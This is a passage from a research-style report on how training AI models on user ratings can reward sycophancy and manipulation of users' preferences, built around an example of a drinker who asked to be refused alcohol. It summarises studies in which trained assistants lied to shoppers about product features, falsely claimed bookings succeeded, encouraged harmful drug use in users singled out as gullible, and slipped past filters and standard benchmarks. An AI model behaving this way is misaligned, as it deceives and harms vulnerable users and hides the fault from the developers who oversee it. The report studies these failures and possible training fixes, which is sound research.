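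Here s is the resulting situation, and U(s) is how good it is for the user. An assistant can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, without improving s.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants, using a language model to play the customer and choose the better of two conversations. One kind of assistant learned from immediate judgements, and the other from judgements made after the simulated customer had found out something about how the purchase turned out. As the first kind trained, the customer's satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. One of these assistants told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had one, when neither did.

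The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two kinds of assistant. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked about the products, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product. A purchase scored −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Not buying scored 0.

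| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which assistant was misleading its customers.

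The result applies less directly to the drinker. The researchers assigned each shopper's requirement, and the assistant could not change it, so hindsight only had to correct a false belief about a product. A drinker who asks for wine and receives it has no such false belief to correct. Hindsight could help with the assistant's claim that one drink does no harm, since the user would see what happened over the following weeks. But a user who was still drinking when they judged those weeks might be content with them.

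### When the low rating is right

A low rating for a refusal can also be correct. The user might want the wine for guests, or might have decided after careful thought that moderate drinking suits them better than abstinence. The assistant might have misunderstood the original request. Refusal can even be dangerous, because people who are severely dependent on alcohol can have seizures if they stop suddenly. Any of these users might rate the refusal at −5 and the order at +4, as a user with a craving would, so an evaluator cannot tell from the ratings alone which ones should count.

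The studies of agreeable answers are open to a similar objection. In the live chats, the criticising chatbot followed instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave these instructions in a preprint of the same title. Some participants had presumably behaved well and were right to give the chatbot's advice a low rating. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so they do not show how people would rate one that asked questions before taking a side. The researchers explain that they left it out because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

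Sharma and colleagues likewise allow that their thumbs-up results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which they do not consider harmful in itself. They also warn that an assistant that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it means well. This is the usual objection to paternalism, and it applies to an assistant that refuses a user alcohol because it disapproves of drinking. The assistant in the running example is easier to defend because the user asked it to refuse, but less so if the user has sincerely changed their mind.

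Sometimes people object to the wording more than to the restriction. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 request-response pairs in which the assistant handled potentially harmful requests in different ways. Participants' reactions depended heavily on the type of response and hardly at all on the user's actual motive. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine language models tested rarely gave this kind of response, and the six reward models undervalued it.

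Those requests were potentially harmful, and ordering wine is a different kind of request. Still, the drinking user's −5 rating could partly be a reaction to a curt or preachy refusal. An assistant that declined the order but offered to talk, or to ask again in the morning, might earn a better rating while keeping the restriction.

### Information that would separate the cases

Developers could start by showing annotators the earlier request. Annotators might then be able to tell whether the user meant to rule out wine for guests, and whether they said what should happen if they changed their mind. If annotators who see the whole history rate the refusal much higher than those who see only the last exchange, missing context explains much of the low score. Developers could also vary the wording of a refusal while keeping the decision the same, to measure how much of the score depends on tone.

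To tell a craving from a considered change of mind, developers could ask the same user to rate the refusal again at a calmer time. When to ask depends on how long each state lasts. A real craving may pass by the next morning, but in the running example, a drinking user has only a 25% chance of being resolved even after four weeks of the assistant doing nothing. So a second rating of −5 at that point would be weak evidence of a considered change of mind.

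The assistant should also have as little chance as possible to influence the second answer. A user who approves of the wine after a month of reassurance may have thought it over, or may have absorbed what the assistant told them. Developers could compare such users with a randomly chosen group who had no assistant that month. If approval is much more common with the assistant, the assistant probably caused some of it, though the comparison would not show which individuals changed their minds for their own reasons.

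Outcomes also provide evidence, especially where the advice included a prediction. Records of the user's drinking, sleep and missed work could show whether one drink did no harm, but not how much the pleasure of drinking should count against any harm. A well-informed user might still weigh these differently on a sober morning and on the evening after a bad day, and collecting more ratings would measure that disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

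## What experiments and deployed assistants show

An assistant gains from talking a drinker out of a resolution only if training on users' feedback produces that kind of talk, the talk changes the user, and the changed user gives higher ratings than before. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, using simulated users to study the training and real people to study how users change. There is very little evidence about whether changed users give higher ratings.

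### Training on feedback from simulated users

To find out what training on user feedback produces, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and placed it in four settings:

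| Setting | The user's situation | The assistant's behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Tempted by something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourages it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Advice | Unsure whether to try something harmful, such as drinking or smoking | Leaves out the risks, so the user tries it more often |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see this | Claims the booking succeeded, or talks the user out of it |
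| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their political views | Agrees strongly, even with extreme views |

A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than from comparisons between two answers. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated assistant until the ratings stopped rising. Before training, the assistant almost never behaved harmfully, except sometimes in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

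At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Many real people with a drinking problem would prefer an honest reply, so the researchers divided the users into two groups. They instructed the model playing the users that susceptible users wanted approval for the harmful behaviour and that the others wanted the chatbot to advise against it. The assistant received notes on each user's background, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

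The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Pedro, the simulated user with a methamphetamine addiction, who had been clean for three days and could hardly stay awake at work. The chatbot told Pedro to take a small dose to get through the week when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance. It suggested exercise or meditation when the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

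The assistant also learned to target susceptible users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In another test, half the users were susceptible and the only clue was their favourite colour, so the assistant learned to encourage the users who liked red. When the two groups began with identical messages and notes, the assistant could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

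Williams and colleagues' therapy assistant learned to give each user the answer they wanted at the time, much like the policy in the running example that maximises only this week's rating. It had no opportunity to change anyone's preferences, because each conversation consisted of a single reply and the instructions fixed in advance what each simulated user wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. The therapy results show that training on feedback can produce replies that might well influence a real drinker, but they do not show that such replies would succeed.

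The advice setting comes closer to influence as the DR-MDP defines it. After the assistant's first reply, a language model estimated how likely the user was to try the harmful activity. The simulation then told the user whether they had tried it and how it had felt. The researchers made the experience pleasant, which could raise the user's ratings for the rest of the conversation. Training produced first replies that raised later ratings by changing the user's behaviour, but the researchers had built this effect into the simulation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

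Larger models learned similar behaviour, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the original. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and the models behaved no more harmfully than with one or two steps. The theory's prediction about long horizons therefore remains untested in this setup.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people give this kind of feedback. That seems plausible, but real users rate few of their conversations, and inconsistently, which could make a 2% minority harder to detect in training. Some findings do extend to real people. In work that Williams and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.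 In a later shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, assistants trained on a simulated customer's immediate judgements also served real shoppers badly.

### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues found the harmful behaviour surprisingly hard to remove. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did not reduce the harm much, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

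The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those it judged harmful before training. They tried four versions of the filter, including one with a long list of ethical principles and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to encourage harm by training on the borderline cases that remained.

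Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the problem, because training often did not change the assistant's scores. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting largely in place, so a developer who relied on these tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

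The assistant's reasoning was not much help either. When the researchers had the assistant write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT became more sycophantic in April 2025, after OpenAI added user ratings to the training of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the updated model flattered users and also pleased them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

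OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

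This is OpenAI's early assessment, not an experimental result. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company does not report the effect of removing each change separately. The account supports the view that user feedback can push a deployed assistant towards agreement, but it does not show how much of the shift the ratings caused.

Like the benchmarks in the simulated experiment, OpenAI's tests before release failed to reveal the problem. The new model did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

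The account contains no measurements of users' beliefs or habits, so it does not show whether the model changed anyone. The update was also available for only a few days.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people tire of. But as the running example showed, a longer horizon can also reward an assistant for undermining a user's resolution. Long-term satisfaction is therefore a safer target only if influencing the user does not raise it.

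### How people change over weeks of conversation

Measuring influence fully requires a group without an assistant, which many trials lack. But a trial that randomly assigns people to one of two assistants can detect influence. If the two groups end up in different cognitive states, at least one assistant must have moved its users away from the natural reward distribution (the one expected without an assistant), though the trial can't show which.

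In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it).

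People who chatted for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent, used the chatbot more compulsively and socialised less. But participants decided how long to chat, and loneliness may have led some to chat more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, lists the two questions the researchers registered in advance, which concerned voice and topic, not the amount of use.

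After adjusting for usage, Fang and colleagues found that people in both voice groups were less dependent than those who used text. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. Random assignment makes these comparisons better evidence of influence. However, voice also led people to chat for longer, and adjusting for usage can distort the comparison when the treatment itself changes usage. Dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes such as holidays or the season.

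In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that behave as if they want a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing emotions, claiming experiences of their own and showing a personal interest. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that produces this behaviour. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the assistant, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

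They distinguished between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. In addiction, wanting can persist after liking has faded. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Average difference | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | The difference fell from 11 to 4 |
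| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | Measured at the end |

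The results for companionship and consciousness are the clearest signs of influence, because they concern what people want and believe about AI in general. Users were randomly assigned to the versions and ended up with different attitudes, so at least some versions must have influenced them. In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people hold only one conversation each, and found no significant effect on their wish for companionship a month later.

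For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as an early sign of dependence, and estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For another 45%, liking and wanting rose together, which is not necessarily a problem.

This evidence of dependence is limited. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and the researchers did not follow them long enough to see whether it passed. Relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health over the month. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects on attachment, while the warmest put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth with the greatest effect.

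An assistant that agrees with people can also change where they look for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. For three weeks, those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day.

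People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among those who used the sycophantic assistant than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic assistant's users also reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. Both effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in intellectual humility or in how certain people felt about their own views after each conversation. The trial included a group without an assistant, but these comparisons are with the neutral assistant, so they do not measure how far the sycophantic assistant moved people from where they would have been without one.

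Records of ordinary use cover far more people than experiments do, but they have no comparison group. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that harm had happened. About 1 in 2,100 contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users with distorted beliefs had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. The true rates may be higher, since people may not return to tell a chatbot what went wrong. But some users may already have been moving towards these beliefs, and a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the assistant.

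### Chatbots that help people drink less

Trials of chatbots for alcohol use measure the states that matter in the running example. The participants are seeking help to change, so they want this influence.

In *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 93 patients with alcohol use disorder in a Chinese hospital. All of them received medication, exercise and education about their condition. Over four weeks, 47 patients, chosen at random, also had ten sessions with an animated therapist on a tablet. The therapist used cognitive behavioural therapy to help them recognise and change the thoughts and habits that led them to drink. It followed a fixed script and did not learn from patients' ratings.

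Patients marked their craving on a line from 0 to 10. Craving rose in both groups after they left hospital, but it rose 1.81 points less after one month and 1.97 points less after three among those who had used the app. Li and colleagues cite one point as a clinically important difference. The estimates are imprecise, however, and the effect at three months could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 3.61 points. Patients also knew which treatment they had received, and this could have affected how they reported their craving.

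The effect on drinking was weaker. After one month, patients who had used the app had 2.77 times the odds of having avoided relapse (plausible range 1.11 to 6.91). The researchers counted everyone they could not reach as relapsed, and the benefit was sensitive to this assumption. After three months, the relapse rates did not differ. In the running example, one refusal always restores the user's resolution, but here ten sessions reduced craving without a lasting effect on relapse.

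Other trials also report benefits. *A systematic review of chatbot-assisted interventions for substance use* found 13 studies that tested effectiveness, all of which reported a significant effect. In one, biochemical tests confirmed that 26% of smokers with a chatbot had quit, compared with 18.8% of those without it. For binge drinking, the review gives an odds ratio of 0.32, meaning that the odds were about two thirds lower. Researchers not publishing failures may partly explain why every study reported an effect. Some of the studies also had no control group and only compared people before and after they used the chatbot.

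Before-and-after comparisons are particularly hard to interpret for alcohol because many people cut down without help. *A Narrative Review of Alcohol Prevention Interventions Among Older Adults* describes a trial in which Sedotto and colleagues randomly assigned adults to a chatbot that checked on them daily or to a smartphone app. Overall, participants had about one fewer drink per drinking day and 28% more days without alcohol. Since everyone received one of the two programs, it is unclear from the trial how much of this would have happened anyway.

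The trials suggest that a chatbot can reduce craving in users who want to reduce it, at least for a few months and alongside other treatment. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot could also increase craving, but none of the trials tested that. The trials also do not show whether training on ratings would produce a chatbot that helps.

### Whether changed users give better ratings

Whether influence on users raises the assistant's score may depend on what the developer counts.

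In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually found the relationship-seeking assistants less engaging, while those with colder versions came to like theirs more. If the difference in ratings kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after about 11 more sessions. The researchers conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Training on several months of ratings might therefore discourage it, just as a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. Over the month they studied, though, the relationship-seeking versions still had the higher average rating, mainly because of their early appeal.

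A developer who counted return visits might favour the warmer assistants for longer. Relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more likely to want AI companionship in future, and people who felt the first more strongly were also more likely to report the second. But the researchers decided how often participants chatted, so the trial measured only what participants intended and does not show whether those with a warmer assistant would have come back more often.

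The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some evidence that using an assistant can raise the ratings people later give it. Participants felt more understood by their assistant as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase probably came from changes in the participants or in what they chose to discuss. However, the other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

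In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly try all three kinds of assistant and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people had not spent weeks with any of the assistants, so the result shows what they already preferred.

Researchers could test the effect on later ratings by offering the same choice to people who had just spent several weeks with different assistants, and by asking them all to rate the same set of agreeable and candid replies. Because the replies would be the same, differences between the groups would come from how the assistants had changed them. If people who had used the sycophantic assistant rated agreeable replies higher than the other groups did, training over that period could reward the assistant for changing them. If they had grown tired of agreement,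 training over a longer horizon would discourage sycophancy. Such a trial would be unethical in the drinker's case, because it would assign people who are trying to stop drinking to an assistant that encourages them to drink.

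## Training objectives meant to remove the incentive

Developers don't need to wait for such trials to look for an objective that no longer rewards changing the user. The obvious thing to change is whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One is real-time reward, which scores each step by the user's state at the time. The other seven each have a sensible motive, but simple examples expose weaknesses in all of them. This report adds the calculations for the drinker, which are not in their paper.

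### Scoring by the final state

People often understand an experience better once it is over. Final reward therefore scores every step by the state the user is in after the last one:

U_FR(ξ) = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

A developer comes close to this objective by asking the user for one thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a conversation and training on it as a rating of the whole conversation.

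Final reward has the same problem as delayed ratings. The assistant's actions help determine whether the user is drinking or still resolved when they give the rating, and a user whom an order has led to drink rates it higher than a resolved user rates a refusal. Indulging is therefore best even with a horizon of one week, and over H weeks it earns 4H points against 2H for declining. Under real-time reward, the first order lost 5 points, and persuasion took five weeks to earn more than declining. Under final reward, the first order loses no points, because by the end the user approves of it too.

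### Scoring by the initial state

One might expect an assistant to have no reason to change the user if the change cannot affect the ratings that count. Initial reward applies this idea by using the user's first state throughout:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

A developer would be using something like this objective if they fitted a reward model to one user's current preferences and then trained an assistant on long simulated conversations with that user.

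If a drinker starts out resolved, the best policy is to decline every week, as they asked, because the resolved user rates every refusal +2 and every order −5, including those that would happen while they were drinking. If the user starts out drinking, the best policy is to indulge them every week. The same person could therefore end up with either assistant, depending on whether they installed it on the morning of the resolution or on an evening when they were drinking.

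Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, because the assistant keeps a person with one reward function when they would otherwise have changed to another. They adapt the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a society. A user who starts out drinking has a 32% chance of being resolved in week 10 without an assistant, and no chance if the assistant places an order every week. If a friend persuades the user to stop, the assistant places the next order anyway, since the new resolution doesn't affect the score. Refitting the reward function every few months may not help, because the developers would probably find the user still drinking and fit the same function again.

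Lock-in can also involve obstructing someone. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooperative video game Overcooked in which the player cares about the team's score but also prefers one of two jobs, putting onions into pots or delivering finished dishes. Doing a job makes the player like it more. Suppose a player who initially enjoys only deliveries is about to put an onion into a pot on the way past. This would raise the team's score, but it would also make the player like the onion job more and lead to fewer deliveries. A robot partner trained on the player's initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block the way to the pot.

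Initial reward can even favour moving a person out of the state whose ratings it counts. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. Initial reward counts only the ambitious Derek's ratings, so the best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely. The more he hates being a poet, the worse this policy scores by real-time reward, and there is no limit to how bad the score can be.

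A more contrived case shows how this can happen. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The assistant can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration, and it has to raise it to three to get him to drink two. The original Charlie would rate this outcome at 0, up from −1 at the start. The anxious Charlie rates it at −5, even though he now drinks the amount he originally wanted.

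### Scoring one step at a time

An assistant cannot plan to raise later ratings if its objective leaves them out. One-step reward, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic reward, chooses each action to maximise

E[ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

For the drinker, this is the policy already described of declining while they are resolved and indulging while they are drinking.

An assistant trained on one-step reward appears to behave the same as one trained on initial reward until something else changes the user. If a friend talks a drinking user into stopping, the one-step assistant declines the next request, whereas the assistant trained on initial reward keeps ordering. The one-step assistant adapts much more readily to such changes, but it cannot choose actions whose benefits come later. Refusing a drinking user loses 5 points this week, and no number of contented sober weeks afterwards can make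 up for it. One-step reward can also favour clickbait, and in Derek's case it favours pushing him towards poetry, because his ambitious self approves at the time.

### Choosing which state to trust

A developer who is sure that one state judges correctly can score everything by that state, θ*. This is privileged reward:

U(ξ) = Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Some proposals to remove the incentive to change users would correct people's ratings for known biases, or use the ratings people would give if they knew more and thought faster.

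Whatever state the user starts in, the assistant declines every week if the developer chooses the resolved state and indulges every week if the developer chooses the drinking state. The resolved state fits the morning request, so privileged reward may well be the right objective for this user. But the assistant also serves people who have thought carefully and decided to drink in moderation, and a developer who chooses the resolved state for everyone overrules them.

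The choice also has a drawback that does not appear in the original numbers, where one refusal always restores the resolution. In the variation where the assistant has a weaker effect, a user whose assistant always declines still spends a third of their time in the drinking state, and rates every refusal in that state −5. Week after week, the developer has to believe that those ratings should not count. Derek's case is relevant here too, because even if his ambitious self is the one to trust, acting on that self's ratings turns him into someone who disagrees with them.

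### Scoring by the states the user would have had

Natural shifts reward tries to avoid lock-in without letting the assistant pick its judge. It scores each action by the states the user would probably have been in at that point without the assistant:

U(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

For a drinker who starts out resolved, each action's score in a given week is the average that unassisted users gave it for that week in the imagined survey. The best policy is therefore to decline in weeks 1 and 2, do nothing in weeks 3 to 6, and indulge from week 7 onwards.

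The assistant follows this schedule whatever state the actual user is in. After two weeks of support and four weeks of silence, a user has a 49% chance of being resolved in week 7, compared with 41% if they had never had the assistant. The assistant then orders alcohol, and from week 8 onwards every user is drinking. Left alone, a third of them would have been resolved in the long run. Because the objective now includes the relapse that the developers expected, the assistant causes it even in users who had avoided it.

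If the user starts out drinking, the natural chance of drinking never falls below two thirds, so the best policy is to indulge the user from the first week.

Carroll and colleagues' milder criticism is that using this objective means giving up on helping people do better than they would alone. It can also favour influence that the person will regret. Without the assistant, Derek would stay ambitious and idle, so the objective again uses the ambitious Derek's ratings, and the best policy again makes him a poet.

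### Forbidding influence

If choosing the right ratings doesn't remove the incentive, a developer could forbid influence outright. Constrained real-time reward keeps the user's ratings at each moment but allows only policies that leave the natural reward distribution as it was:

maximise E[ Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

In most of the examples in the 2024 paper, the only policy that satisfies this objective is inaction. The objective is nearly as restrictive in the drinking example. Every refusal or order changes the user's chance of being resolved the following week, so a deterministic assistant, which always does the same thing in the same situation, must do nothing in every week before the last, even though the user asked for help.

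The assistant that picks its actions at random in the natural proportions satisfies the constraint, and it is the best policy until the last week. Over five weeks with a user who starts out resolved, it earns 7.9 points on average, while the best deterministic policy earns 3.0. The objective therefore ranks an assistant that randomly decides the user's state every week above one that stays silent.

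Both assistants may act freely in the last week, because the constraint covers only the states in which the user gives ratings, and the last action affects only the state after those. In week 5 they therefore decline if the user is resolved and indulge if the user is drinking, and the calculation leaves out the effect on the user. If a developer trained an assistant on consecutive five-week episodes, its actions in every fifth week would be unconstrained.

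### Requiring approval from every state

Some influence is the point of the product, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose an objective called ParetoUD, which allows influence that the user would approve of in every state. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction, by the ratings of every state the user could reach:

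EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop), for every θ

The developer then discards any passing policy if another passing policy scores higher by at least one state's ratings and no lower by any other's.

ParetoUD works when the states disagree only about details. For example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer to have been encouraged to cook, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer to have been encouraged to teach. But Taylor rates staying stuck as the worst outcome in every state, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to encourage either career. It would also allow an assistant to refuse alcohol to a person who hates the refusal but thinks, even while craving a drink, that the assistant should refuse.

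The drinker in the running example is not like that. Let D be the expected number of weeks in which the assistant declines, and I the expected number in which it indulges. Doing nothing scores zero in both states, so a policy passes only if

2D − 5I ≥ 0 (by the resolved user's ratings)

−5D + 4I ≥ 0 (by the drinking user's ratings)

The first inequality requires at least 2.5 refusals for every order, and the second requires at least 1.25 orders for every refusal. An assistant can satisfy both only if D and I are both zero, which means doing nothing. Timing, randomness and a longer horizon make no difference, because only the two totals appear in the inequalities.

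*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 proposal for treating alignment as governing how preferences change, makes a similar general objection, that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice because inaction always passes the test. The prediction is plausible, but the reason is incomplete. Inaction passes because the test compares it with itself, but the developer still discards it if a better policy also passes, so it is strong disagreement between the states that leaves the assistant idle.

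When the two sets of ratings disagree less strongly, ParetoUD can permit an assistant that alternates between supporting the user's resolution and helping to break it, which is hardly what the user wanted in either state. Suppose the resolved user rated an order at −2 instead of −5, and the drinking user rated a refusal at −2 instead of −5. An assistant that refused in three weeks out of five and placed the order in the other two would then total +2 under each set of ratings. It would pass, and no other passing policy would score higher under both.

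One technical advantage of ParetoUD is that it never compares ratings from different states. Multiplying all the drinking user's ratings by ten would leave both inequalities unchanged, but would make indulging look far better under final reward. The last column of the table shows which objectives need ratings from different states to share a scale.

| Objective | Best policy if the user starts out resolved | Best policy if the user starts out drinking | Needs a shared scale |
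|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward, five weeks or more | Always indulge | Always indulge | Yes |
| Final reward | Always indulge | Always indulge | Yes |
| Initial reward | Always decline | Always indulge | No |
| One-step reward | Decline while resolved | Indulge while drinking | No |
| Privileged reward, resolved state chosen | Always decline | Always decline | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Decline in weeks 1 and 2, do nothing in weeks 3 to 6, then indulge | Always indulge | Yes |
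| Constrained real-time reward, deterministic assistant | Do nothing until the last week | Do nothing until the last week | No |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | No |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes ParetoUD, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. That seems sensible in the case of Bob's conspiracy theories, but less convincing for the drinker, who wanted an assistant because they expected their own preferences to conflict.

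### Penalising shifts in a simulated recommender

A developer could also combine several imperfect objectives, in the hope that their faults partly cancel. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* reports such an experiment with simulated users. Each user's preferences determined how much they enjoyed an item, and drifted towards whatever the user expected the recommender to offer. The researchers made users more predictable in some regions of the space of preferences than in others, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users into the more predictable regions.

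Since a real company cannot observe users' preferences, the researchers first trained a neural network to infer them. It learned from 7,500 sequences of ten choices each and predicted how users would change under a recommender not yet deployed. On sequences it had not seen, it did almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

They then trained recommenders to maximise the sum of three terms, with equal weights:

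r(uₜ) + r(u₀) + r(uₜ^rnd)

Each term measures how well the user's chosen items suit a set of preferences. The first term uses the user's present preferences, the second their initial ones, and the third the ones they would have had if the recommender had picked items at random. The sum is roughly real-time reward plus initial reward plus natural shifts reward, except that the natural shifts term uses a random recommender instead of inaction as its baseline.

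| Total value of the chosen items, judged by | One-step recommender, no penalty | Long-horizon recommender, no penalty | Long-horizon recommender, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences until they liked items that would have been worthless to them at the start. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both reference points.

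These figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained and evaluated the recommenders with the learned network instead, it still ranked them correctly but greatly overestimated the harmful one's score. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's three-part total at 7.17, when the true value was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true value 15.52. A company that used such a network to decide whether a recommender was safe enough to release would therefore make its largest error on the more harmful system.

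The experiment shows that the penalty can work when users behave as the designers assume. It provides weaker evidence that the penalty measures the right thing, because the penalised recommender did best on the quantities it was trained on.

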